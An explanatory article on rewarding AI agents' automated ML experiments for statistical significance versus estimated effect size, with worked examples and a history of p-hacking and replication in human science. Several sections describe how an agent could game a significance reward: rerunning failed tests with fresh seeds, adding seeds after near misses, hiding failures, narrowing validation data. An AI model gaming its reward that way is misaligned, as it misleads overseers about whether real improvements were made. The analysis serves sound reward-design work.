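# Rewarding automated experiments for statistical significance or for estimated effect size

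## What are the two ways of rewarding an automated experiment?

An automated experiment is one that an AI system designs, runs and interprets without a person involved at each step. In machine learning, these experiments are usually about training another model. An AI agent (a language model that can write files and run programs) edits the code that trains a small model, runs the training and gets a number that measures how well the small model turned out. There are two ways to turn that number into a reward. A *significance reward* is a fixed amount if the result passes a significance test (a check that luck alone would rarely produce a result this good) and nothing otherwise. An *effect reward* is proportional to the measured size of the improvement.

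The practice became widely known in March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent working on the training code of a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, and that the same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy called the system autoresearch. The word has since taken on a more general meaning, and Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, use it for any loop in which an agent tries changes to a program one after another and discards those that don't raise the program's score.

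### From an idea to a number

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a clear example of such a loop. One language model, the ideator, writes research ideas in ordinary prose. An automated executor then turns each idea into a measurement. It asks a language model for ten versions of the code edits at once, sends back any that do not fit the existing code for up to two rounds of repair, and uses the first that fits. A scheduler finds free processors, and a worker program trains the model and uploads the results.

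One of the two research problems that Si and colleagues set up concerns a language model with 124 million parameters that trains for a fixed 25 minutes. The model is judged by its *loss*, the average error in predicting the next piece of a text that was not in the training data, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The unmodified code reaches a loss of 3.255, which is the baseline an idea has to beat.

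The resulting number can be used to select ideas. Si and colleagues ran an evolutionary search in rounds of 80 ideas. They put the ideas that had beaten the baseline back into the ideator's prompt and asked for variants, then filled the rest of each round with new ideas. This scheme changes only the set of surviving ideas, not the ideator itself.

The number can instead serve as a training signal. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs that received a high reward become more likely. In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues trained an ideator this way on batches of 128 ideas. The reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if an idea's code failed to run. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, similarly trained a much smaller model on the scores of its own machine-learning scripts, minus a penalty for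 the time each script took.

Search and training both push towards whatever is rewarded, so most of the argument about the two rules applies to either. But a bad rule used for search leaves useless edits in one code base, while a bad rule used for training changes the agent, which then goes on to other problems.

### Why one number is not enough

Running the same training code twice gives two different losses. Each run starts from random weights and reads its data in a shuffled order, both of which depend on a number called the seed, and parallel hardware adds small rounding differences. *Seed noise* is the resulting variation in loss when nobody has changed the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to a reward signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", because the loss either went down or did not. The signal is scalar, but seed noise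 makes it ambiguous, since the loss can go down even when the code is the same.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, compares rerunning a training recipe with different seeds to measuring the same object twice to find out how precise the ruler is. Its earlier comparisons between recipes had treated the measurements as exact. When the experimenters reran one recipe with different seeds, the spread in results was about twice the error bar usually quoted, which covers only the finite size of the test set.

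The size of the noise depends heavily on the set-up. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures it by training the same configuration under several seeds and taking the standard deviation of the final scores, though this takes too much compute for large models. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats over five seeds for a model of 50 million parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives 0.0082 for a model of 300 million parameters trained on little data.

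That second paper also varied the sources of randomness separately. Changing only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. If the two added as independent errors, varying both would give about 0.0105, but the experiment found 0.0082. These figures are rough because each condition had only five runs, but they fit earlier findings that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. Fixing the data order while letting the initial weights vary therefore removes very little noise.

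The experimenter wants to know the *true effect*, which is the average improvement over endless reruns with and without the change, but has only an *estimate* of it from a few runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that tunes control policies for spacecraft. Jain and Linares point out that the agent must search on single noisy runs, while any honest claim has to be about the average over seeds. They also fix the sign of every comparison so that positive means better. For a loss, the improvement is the baseline's loss minus the loss with the change, so an estimate of 0.001 means that the loss fell by 0.001 nats.

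### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes a change to the training of a small language model. It trains the model 8 times with the change and 8 times without it, using different seeds, and compares the average final loss of the two groups. The standard deviation of the final loss between seeds is 0.0014 nats.

These are realistic numbers. The figure of 0.0014 comes from a May 2026 write-up by the blogger djdumpling. With two classmates, djdumpling was trying to set a record in the speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. They screened each idea with a single run and typically did eight runs for the ideas that passed. *Prime Agent* (2026), which had agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps, also verified each record by averaging over eight seeds.

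An average of 8 runs moves around less than a single run does. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. With a standard deviation σ between seeds and n runs in each arm of the comparison, it is

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{2/n} = 0.0014 \times \sqrt{2/8} = 0.0007.$$

The 2 is there because the baseline's average is as noisy as the other one. With one run per arm, the standard error would be about 0.0020. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it from 0.0007 to 0.00035 would take 32 runs per arm.

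If the change does nothing, the estimate will still scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Only improvements are of interest, so the *p-value* used here is one-sided. It is the probability of estimating an improvement at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. An estimate of 0.0007 has a p-value of about 0.16, and an estimate of 0.0014 has one of about 0.023. Neither figure is the probability that the change does nothing, because the calculation assumes that from the start.

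A significance test needs a *cutoff*, usually a p-value of 5%. On the bell curve, that is an estimate 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 0.00115 nats in the example. A change with no effect passes this cutoff in one of every twenty experiments on average.

A good change can also fail to get over it. *Power* is the probability that an experiment with a given true effect passes the test. For a true effect δ and a cutoff of c standard errors it equals Φ(δ/s − c), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In the example:

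| True effect (nats) | In standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.0007 | 1 | 26% |
| 0.0014 | 2 | 64% |
| 0.0021 | 3 | 91% |

For the speedrun, djdumpling treated any effect smaller than about one standard deviation between seeds (0.0014 nats) as undetectable. In the table, however, an improvement of exactly that size fails the test more than a third of the time, and an improvement half that size still passes in about a quarter of experiments.

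Experimenters often plan for a power of 80%. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up numerical code, calculates that a two-sided 5% test reaches this power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. The one-sided test in the example needs about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.0017 nats. Results on the benchmark vary so much between attempts that a comparison over 40 programs can reliably detect only speed ratios of at least 1.3 for one model and 2.0 for another.

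### The two rules

Write d for the estimate and s for its standard error. The significance reward is

$$R_{\text{sig}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d/s > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the effect reward is

$$R_{\text{eff}} = d.$$

The effect reward is negative when the change appears to make the model worse. Multiplying the effect reward by a constant changes nothing important. Si and colleagues used 1 divided by the loss as their training reward, which is an effect reward on another scale. Near their baseline, reducing the loss by 0.0042 nats raises this reward by about 0.0004, whereas a crash reduces it from the unmodified code's 0.307 to 0.

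Here is what three results from the worked example would earn, with c at 1.645.

| Estimate (nats) | Estimate / standard error | p-value | Significance reward | Effect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0011 | 1.57 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0012 | 1.71 | 0.043 | 1 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0042 | 6.00 | one in a billion | 1 | 0.0042 |

The first two results differ by a seventh of a standard error. They are practically the same as evidence, and a rerun could easily reverse their order, yet the significance reward gives full credit to one and none to the other. It also gives no more credit for an estimate three and a half times as large. The effect reward gives the first two results nearly equal credit and the larger one credit in proportion to its size.

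But s does not appear in the effect reward. If the agent had obtained its 0.0012 from a single run per arm, the p-value would be about 0.27. A difference that large could easily arise by chance, yet the effect reward would still be 0.0012.

The keep-if-better loop also fits the first formula, with c at zero and one run per arm. A change that does nothing then passes half the time. Zanolini and Le tested this when training a small language model, using an edit that only renamed a variable, and the check accepted it 8 times in 20. Raising c to 1.645 cuts the expected rate of accepting a change that does nothing from one in two to one in twenty per attempt. Keeping the best of many attempts adds another bias, which Hu and Tang measured in language models that rewrite their own instructions (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026).

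The cutoff of 1.645 is correct only if the experimenter already knows how noisy the training is, and the example treats the noise, 0.0014, as known. If the experimenter had to estimate it from the same 16 runs, a worthless change would pass about 6% of the time at that cutoff, and the error rate would be higher with fewer runs. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes an acceptance test on 5 to 11 pairs of runs that passed changes with no real gain about 7 to 9% of the time instead of 5%, before counting the effect of early stopping and repeated tests. A slightly higher cutoff, 1.76 for 16 runs, corrects for the small sample.

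Some pass/fail rewards resemble significance rewards but set a fixed threshold for effect size. Jain and Linares credit an improvement only if it is at least twice the standard deviation between seeds. In the worked example, that threshold would be 0.0028 nats, or four standard errors, and it would stay there however many runs the agent did, whereas a significance cutoff falls as runs accumulate. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives full credit for an optimisation when the code exceeds a preset speedup, which ranges from 1.2 to 37.6 times depending on the step. Of the optimisation steps that missed full credit, 88.2% had produced correct code that was not fast enough. The reward alone cannot distinguish a near miss from no speedup, so the paper lists the raw speedups separately. A significance reward has the same limitation, but unlike a fixed threshold, it involves a test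 against noise.

Both rules calculate the reward from the estimated effect, which is the true effect plus noise from the random seeds, so we can learn little from a single reward about what a rule encourages. A learning algorithm's behavior depends on the average reward over possible seeds. We therefore need to know how much each rule rewards a change with a given true effect on average, and how that average shifts when the agent picks a different idea or number of runs.

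We also need to establish how an agent could earn the reward without making a real improvement. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions loops that raised their score by changing the seeds or narrowing the validation data, without improving the underlying capability.

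## What does a reward for passing a significance test teach an optimiser to do?

The significance reward is always 0 or 1, so its average over possible seeds is the probability that the experiment passes. That is the power of the test, Φ(δ/s − c), for a true effect δ and a standard error s. The effect reward averages out to δ itself. In the worked example, with 8 seeds per arm, the two rules compare like this:

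| True effect (nats) | Average significance reward | Average effect reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.0007 | 0.26 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0014 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| 0.0028 | 0.99 | 0.0028 |
| 0.0056 | 1.00 | 0.0056 |

Under a significance reward, an agent gains almost nothing by improving an idea that already passes reliably. Doubling the true effect from 0.0007 to 0.0014 nats raises the average reward by 0.38. Doubling it from 0.0028 to 0.0056 nats raises the reward by less than 0.01, although the improvement to the model is four times as large. The average reward rises fastest when the true effect is at the cutoff, 0.00115 nats, where an idea passes half the time. An extra 0.0001 nats of true effect adds about 0.057 to the average reward there, but less than 0.004 at 0.0028 nats.

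Rewarding significance can lead an agent to choose a safe change over a risky one with a larger average gain. Suppose one change is certain to gain 0.0028, and another has equal chances of gaining 0.0084 or nothing. The risky change gains 0.0042 on average, so it earns more under the effect reward. Under the significance reward, the safe change earns 0.99 on average and the risky one about 0.52.

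The significance reward favours safe gains when they are large enough to pass, but for weaker ideas it favours gambles. A certain gain of 0.0003 passes only 11% of the time, while an even chance of gaining or losing 0.0014 passes about 32% of the time, even though its average gain is zero. The possible loss barely lowers the reward, because a harmful change earns 0 and a change with no effect earns only 0.05.

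### More seeds or more attempts

Finding a better idea is what the experimenter wants from the agent, and up to about four standard errors the significance reward does encourage it. But the agent can also raise δ/s by shrinking s. To pass 80% of the time, a change needs a true effect of about 2.49 standard errors, which takes

$$n = 2\,(2.49)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per arm. For a true effect of 0.0002 nats, a seventh of the standard deviation between seeds, n comes to about 600. With 8 seeds the same change passes about 9% of the time. The extra 1,200 or so training runs have turned a trivial improvement into a likely success, while its average effect reward is still 0.0002.

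The American Statistical Association warned in *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if there is enough data or the measurement is precise enough. *Too Big to Fail* (2013) surveyed information systems research, where studies often have well over 10,000 observations, and found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. Few agents could complete 10,000 training runs, but an agent that compares prompts or times short programs can easily collect that many measurements.

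A change whose true effect is exactly zero passes 5% of the time, however many seeds the agent runs. But few edits to training code have an effect of exactly zero. With unlimited seeds, every edit that helps at all would pass, and the reward would no longer distinguish large improvements from negligible ones.

The agent can also simply try more often. If it tests 20 worthless ideas once each, the probability that at least one passes is

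$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The agent can also get a single worthless idea to pass by rerunning the test with fresh seeds. In ten tries, such an idea passes at least once with probability 0.40. If the agent doesn't report the failures, the one success looks like any other significant result, which is why the ASA statement calls for researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran. The incentive to keep testing is strongest when an estimate has just missed the cutoff, and in published human research it has left an excess of results barely past it.

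If an agent gets one reward per experiment and has unlimited compute, it should run as many seeds as it can. If compute is limited, it should usually test more ideas with fewer seeds each. For example, 16 runs are enough to test one idea with 8 seeds per arm, or eight ideas with one run per arm if the agent already knows how large the seed noise is. If every idea has a true effect of 0.0007, testing eight ideas instead of one triples the average total reward, from 0.26 to 0.79. If no idea has any effect, it multiplies the reward by eight, from 0.05 to 0.40.

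*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models a scientist in this position. The scientist has a fixed budget of samples, and setting up each study uses some of it. An exploratory study is published only if its p-value is below 5%, while studies that check earlier findings can be published whatever their p-value. Novel findings earn a career bonus. With effect sizes typical of biomedicine, the scientist does best by putting most of the effort into small exploratory studies with a power of 10 to 40%, and about half of the published conclusions are then wrong.

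In this model, journals can counter the incentive by favouring larger samples, which raises statistical power and the share of correct findings. If they demand samples that are too large, exploratory work falls towards zero. An evaluator of AI agents could similarly set a minimum number of seeds per test. That would stop an agent from splitting its budget into single-seed tests, but the agent could still test many ideas with the minimum number of seeds.

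An agent rewarded for significant results can end up running many weak tests without reasoning about power, because reinforcement learning is a selection process. *The natural selection of bad science* (2016) describes a similar process among researchers. Methods that make positive results more likely help the people who use them get hired and published, so poor methods can spread even among researchers who are doing their best.

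### Probability of improvement and expected improvement

Engineers encountered a similar problem decades ago in *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of search methods for cases where each measurement takes a lot of time or money. A statistical model predicts the result for each untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the search tests the candidate with the highest score.

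In 1964 Harold Kushner suggested using the probability that a candidate improves on the best result so far. As *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) puts it, this amounts to a reward of 1 for any improvement, whatever its size, and 0 otherwise. Jonas Močkus and colleagues, working in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, proposed the expected size of the improvement instead, with a failure counting as zero. If the model predicts an improvement with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the two scores are

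$$\text{PI} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right), \qquad \text{EI} = \mu\,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right) + \tau\,\varphi\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right),$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

Suppose the agent has two candidate changes to its training code. One is a small adjustment that will almost certainly gain 0.0005 nats, give or take 0.0001. The other is a new design that is as likely to hurt as to help, and its gain has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.005 nats.

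| Candidate | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain gain of 0.0005 | almost 1 | 0.0005 |
| Gamble, mean 0, standard deviation 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |

The adjustment has the higher probability of improvement, but the new design has four times the expected improvement. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes choosing by probability of improvement, which is Kushner's rule, as pure exploitation, because it ranks a tiny but near-certain gain above a larger, less certain one. Expected improvement has since become the most common choice, according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018).

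The comparison needs qualifying before it applies to rewards for experiments, because expected improvement counts a failure as zero, while the effect reward goes negative. Under the plain effect reward, the gamble averages 0, so the certain gain scores higher. Counting failures as zero makes sense for a search loop that can discard them, losing only the computing time.

The other qualification is that the significance reward is given only for improvements large enough to pass the test. With 8 seeds per arm, the certain gain of 0.0005 is less than half the cutoff and passes about 18% of the time, while the gamble passes 41% of the time. The certain gain becomes more likely to pass than the gamble only at about 40 seeds per arm, when the cutoff has fallen to roughly 0.0005.

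Kushner's rule has the same sensitivity when it includes a target, so that only improvements beyond a certain size count. *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) compared targets of 1% and 25% on a test problem. The search stayed close to the best point it had already found when the target was 1%, and ranged widely when it was 25%. Jones warned that a search with a high target is slow to refine promising solutions. A significance reward sets the target at c times s, which is 0.00115 nats with 8 seeds per arm and 0.0003 with 128. Using more computing per idea therefore lowers the target and pushes the agent towards safe adjustments, even if nobody wanted to make it more cautious.

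Jones's preferred remedy was to use many targets at once, from low to high. Taken to its limit, this connects the two scores exactly, because the expected improvement equals the probability of beating a target, added up over all targets from zero upwards:

$$\text{EI} = \int_0^\infty P(\text{improvement} > T)\,dT.$$

A pass/fail reward keeps a single slice of that sum.

There is some evidence that AI research agents drift towards safe ideas, although it comes from an experiment with a graded reward. When Si and colleagues trained their ideator by reinforcement learning, 51 of its first 128 ideas were versions of two simple edits: swapping one standard normalisation layer for another, and averaging the weights of copies of the model saved during training. By the end of training, 119 of 128 were. The average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each batch had not improved.

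This reward was 1 divided by the loss, but it behaved much like a fixed reward for code that ran. A crash received 0 and the unmodified code received 0.307. The best solution from the group's separate evolutionary search had a loss of 3.14 and would have received only 0.318. The ideator could therefore increase its reward far more by avoiding crashes than by finding a better method. Code would not receive a significance reward merely for running, but that reward would similarly cap how much a breakthrough could receive.

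### How many passing results are real

A test with a 5% cutoff passes 5% of worthless ideas. It does not follow that 5% of the ideas that pass are worthless. That share also depends on how many good ideas the agent had to begin with, as Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued about medical research. If a share q of the ideas is good, the share of passing ideas that are good is

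$$\frac{q \times \text{power}}{q \times \text{power} + (1-q) \times 0.05}.$$

Suppose the agent tests 1,000 ideas with 8 seeds per arm, and each good idea has a true effect of 0.0014, which gives the test a power of 64%.

| | 10% of ideas are good | 1% of ideas are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that pass | 64 | 6 |
| Worthless ideas that pass | 45 | 50 |
| Share of passing ideas that are good | 59% | 11% |

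According to Fortune, Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or about 3%. If an agent had 20 good ideas of this size among 700, the test would pass about 13 of them and 34 worthless ones.

Pauker (2005) gives a shorter form of the calculation in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*. A pass multiplies the odds that an idea is good by the power divided by the cutoff, which here is 0.64/0.05, or about 13. With a 5% cutoff, this factor cannot exceed 20, which it reaches at a power of 100%. If 1% of ideas are good, then at most 17% of the ideas that pass are good, however many seeds the experiments use.

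Repeated tries make the problem worse. If the agent may test each idea up to ten times and stops at the first success, nearly every good idea passes, but so do 40% of the worthless ones. When 10% of ideas are good, the share of passing ideas that are good falls from 59% to 22%. Ioannidis made the same calculation for ten research teams working on one question, where it is easy to overlook the other teams' failures.

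By contrast, requiring a second pass on fresh seeds raises the share of passing ideas that are good, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed for replicated research findings in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In the example, the share rises from 59% to 95% if 10% of ideas are good, and from 11% to 62% if 1% are. But a good idea then passes only 41% of the time and needs more runs.

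Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formulas work with any p-value, not only 5%. The dispute matters much more for judging a published result, where a reader can see whether it barely passed or passed by six standard errors, than for a significance reward, which is the same in both cases. Even if Ioannidis's calculation is flawed as a model of science, it accurately describes what an agent can learn from being told only that it passed.

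A more serious limitation is that the model treats every idea as either good or worthless. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) reconsiders the model for effects that vary continuously, as the effects of code edits surely do. Suppose the true effects of an agent's ideas follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0007 nats. About 12% of the ideas then pass, and only 6% of those are actually harmful, which is much better than the table suggests. But the passing ideas' estimates average 0.0016 nats, twice their average true effect.

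This exaggeration follows from the cutoff. An estimate has to exceed 0.00115 to pass, so a change with a true effect of 0.0007 can pass only if luck inflates it by at least 64%. The average estimate among results that pass is

$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{pass}] = \delta + s\,\frac{\varphi(c - \delta/s)}{\Phi(\delta/s - c)}.$$

| True effect (nats) | Power | Average estimate if it passes | Exaggeration |
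|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 9% | 0.0015 | 7.4 times |
| 0.0007 | 26% | 0.0016 | 2.2 times |
| 0.0014 | 64% | 0.0018 | 1.3 times |
| 0.0028 | 99% | 0.0028 | 1.0 times |

The true effects in the top three rows differ sevenfold, but the estimates that pass the test are nearly the same. Someone who sees only the passing results could not tell these changes apart.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) named this quantity the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations*. Their figures differ slightly from those above because they use a two-sided test, which also counts significant results in the wrong direction. The ratio is a harmless 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below about 50%. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any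 real difference is well below 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from a survey of that size would exaggerate it by a factor of 25 on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

A significance reward gives the agent 1 for every pass, so exaggerating a passing result earns nothing extra. But the estimates the agent records for passing ideas are still too large on average. If 10% of 1,000 ideas are good, the roughly 109 that pass have an average estimate of 0.0017 nats and an average true effect of 0.0008. Anyone who uses those estimates to budget for a larger training run will expect about twice the real gain.

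### The case for a fixed reward

Because the significance reward is capped, a single erroneous result cannot dominate everything else the agent has learned from. Suppose a bug makes the agent's code measure the loss on text that the model has already seen, and the estimated improvement comes out at 0.5 nats. Under the effect reward, this one error earns as much as 357 real improvements of 0.0014 nats. Under the significance reward, it earns 1, like any other pass, although the agent can collect that reward again by repeating the error.

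A fixed reward also needs no common scale across research problems. Si and colleagues measured one of their problems by loss and the other by accuracy on mathematics questions, and there is no obvious way to compare a drop of 0.004 nats with a gain of two percentage points. A significance reward depends only on whether each result passes a test against its own noise.

Game-playing agents show both the benefit and the drawback of capping rewards. The deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned dozens of Atari games with the same settings, limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Without this limit, a learning rate that suited Pong, where a point is worth 1, would have been far wrong for Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can be worth 1,600. But van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent with capped rewards maximises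 how often it scores, not how much, so in Ms. Pac-Man it valued ghosts no more than pellets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the cap with automatic rescaling of the learning targets. The new agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. But across 57 games the median difference was only 0.4%, and in some games the capped agent did better. In Time Pilot, the uncapped agent went straight for the valuable mothership, while the capped one shot at anything that moved and collected more points in the long run. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that capping can work well when the frequency of rewards is a good proxy for the true objective, but badly otherwise. In research it is often a poor proxy, since one large discovery can be worth more than hundreds of small ones. The cap also discards information that a learning algorithm could use.

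The strongest argument for the significance reward is that it limits false positives. If the agent fixes the number of seeds and the measure in advance, runs a single test, and reports the result whatever it is, it is rewarded for a worthless idea 5% of the time. This rate doesn't depend on how noisy the experiment is, as long as the test uses the right figure for the noise. An evaluator who knows how many tests the agent ran can lower the cutoff to compensate. For 20 tests, lowering it from 5% to 0.25% keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%. The lower cutoff also makes real improvements harder to detect. A change with a true effect of 0.0014 then passes 21% of the time instead of 64%.

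## What happened when human careers depended on significance?

Planning a single test in advance and always reporting its result holds false positives to 5%, but human scientists seldom worked this way. Journals preferred significant results, and universities hired and promoted researchers for what they published. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* (Jerke, Velicu and colleagues, 2025) cites an early survey of roughly 300 psychology articles, more than 97% of which had significant results. For a researcher who needed a job, this worked much like a reward scheme, though nobody designed it as one, because the reward was a publication and it depended on finding significance.

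### From 5% to 61%

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used an ordinary psychology experiment to support an impossible conclusion. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to an instrumental piece, with a p-value of 0.04. Every statement in the write-up was true, but it omitted a third song, a dozen or so other measures, and the fact that the experimenters had checked the results after every ten or so participants to decide whether to continue. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

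To find out how much such choices matter, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was no effect. The basic design had two groups of 20 people.

| Choice left open | False positives, 5% cutoff | False positives, 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
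| Adjust for gender or not | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three groups and drop one or not | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Together, the four choices give a 61% chance of a false positive, compared with about 36% if each added its own separate chance. The chance is higher because the choices multiply the number of possible tests. A researcher can test each measure in each pair of groups, with and without the adjustment, before and after adding people.

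An agent that edits training code has similar choices. It can pick among validation sets, drop a run that diverged, or add seeds after a near miss. In the worked example, if the agent runs 8 seeds per arm and, when the result isn't significant, adds 4 more per arm and tests all 12, a worthless change passes about 7% of the time. Testing more often produces more false positives. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested again after adding each new person to both groups, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time.

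The paper attributes this to researchers' judgment calls rather than to fraud. Researchers have to make many decisions with no obviously right answer, and they tend to find good reasons for the one that gives the better result. In about 30 articles on reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found many different rules for discarding responses that were too fast or too slow, each defensible.

A stricter cutoff reduces false positives but leaves them even further above the advertised rate. With all four choices open, lowering the cutoff from 5% to 1% reduces false positives from 61%, which is 12 times the advertised rate, to 21.5%, which is more than 20 times. Simmons and colleagues also rejected correcting the cutoff for the number of choices, since nobody knows how many choices went into a given result and the correction would itself be another choice. They instead asked researchers to fix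 a stopping rule in advance and disclose it, along with all measures, groups and exclusions.

The 61% figure applies to a researcher who exploits all four choices when there is no real effect. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, although Replicability Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the paper as evidence of a high rate. Researchers had to repeat the experiments to learn how often published results hold up.

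### One hundred repeated experiments

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in an article. It asked the original researchers for their materials and sent them its plan for comment, then registered the plan publicly before collecting data. The new experiments had an average power of 92% to detect effects as large as those originally reported.

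Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The replications had 92% power, so about 89 of the 97 positive findings should have been significant again, but only 35 were. The average effect, measured as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology were significant again, compared with about a quarter in social psychology.

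The observed replication rate of 36% is close to what we would expect if every original effect was real but only half as large as reported. A replication planned for 92% power would then have a power of about 39%. The low rate therefore does not by itself show that nearly two thirds of the findings were false. Selection for significance can exaggerate effects that much without any misconduct, as it did for the weaker changes in the worked example.

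The truth is probably a mixture, because the replicated effects varied by more than sampling error would explain. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the experience of the original or replication team did. Journals had accepted significant results whether the evidence was weak or strong, and so had ignored the most useful predictor of whether a result would replicate.

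### Bunching at the cutoff

Replication is slow and expensive, and it does not show what went wrong in the original study. Another line of research looks for *bunching*, an excess of reported results just on the rewarded side of a cutoff. Sampling error spreads results smoothly across the 5% cutoff, so a jump there must have some other cause.

*Do statistical reporting standards affect what is published?* (Gerber and Malhotra, 2008) introduced the caliper test and applied it to two leading political science journals. The test divides each estimate by its standard error, then counts the results in two narrow bands of equal width on either side of the 5% significance cutoff. Most published tests are two-sided, which puts the cutoff at 1.96, so the bands might be 1.76 to 1.96 and 1.96 to 2.16. If nothing special happens at the cutoff, a result near it should be about equally likely to fall in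 either band. Gerber and Malhotra found so many more results in the upper band that, if both bands were equally likely, the probability of an imbalance at least that large would be about 1 in 32 billion. Crooked Timber's *Attractive Models* (2006) describes the histogram for one of the journals, which has a tall bar just above the cutoff and a short one just below it.

The coin-toss assumption is only approximate. According to Replicability Index's *Caliper Test*, it holds exactly for studies with about 50% power. When power is high, more results fall just above the cutoff than just below it, even if everyone is honest. In one simulation of unbiased, high-powered studies, the caliper test indicated bias every time.

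Comparing bands 10% wide on either side of the cutoff at 1.645 standard errors gives an idea of the size of this error in the worked example. The upper band would contain nearly 50% more of an agent's honest results than the lower one if all its ideas had a true effect of 0.0028 nats, and about a quarter fewer if none of them worked. Anyone who looks for bunching in an agent's results therefore has to compare them with the distribution that honest testing would produce, not with an even split.

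Economists have collected the largest samples. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) gathered 50,000 tests from three top journals and found that the p-values had a two-humped distribution, with too few between 0.25 and 0.10 and too many just below 0.05. They estimated that 10 to 20% of the barely significant results had originally been nonsignificant, and suspected that researchers had tried different statistical models until one gave a significant result.

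If so, bunching should be worse where researchers have more freedom. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes compared research methods across 13,440 tests from 25 economics journals. Randomised trials showed much less bunching than studies using instrumental variables. That method infers causes from data that wasn't randomised, and it involves many debatable choices. Almost a quarter of the marginally significant claims in the instrumental-variable studies were misleading.

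Jerke and colleagues examined 12,340 tests from 571 papers published in a single economics journal from 1959 to 2018. Over the whole period, results were 27% denser just past the 10% cutoff than just before it and 13% denser just past the 5% cutoff, with no step at 1%. They had expected bunching to grow as competition for publication increased, but it was present from the start, and the cutoffs where it appeared changed over time. In the first thirty years there was a large step at the 10% cutoff and no clear one at the 5% cutoff. In the last fifteen, results were about 30% denser just past the 10% cutoff and 17% denser just past the 5% cutoff. The early figures are rough because they rest on fewer than 1,000 tests, but the change suggests that bunching follows whichever cutoff people expect to be judged by.

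Some of it may come from rounding. Jerke and colleagues give the example of a coefficient of 0.585 with a standard error of 0.304, a ratio of 1.92, which is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Correctly rounding the two numbers to 0.59 and 0.30 raises the ratio to 1.97, so the result passes without anyone having invented anything.

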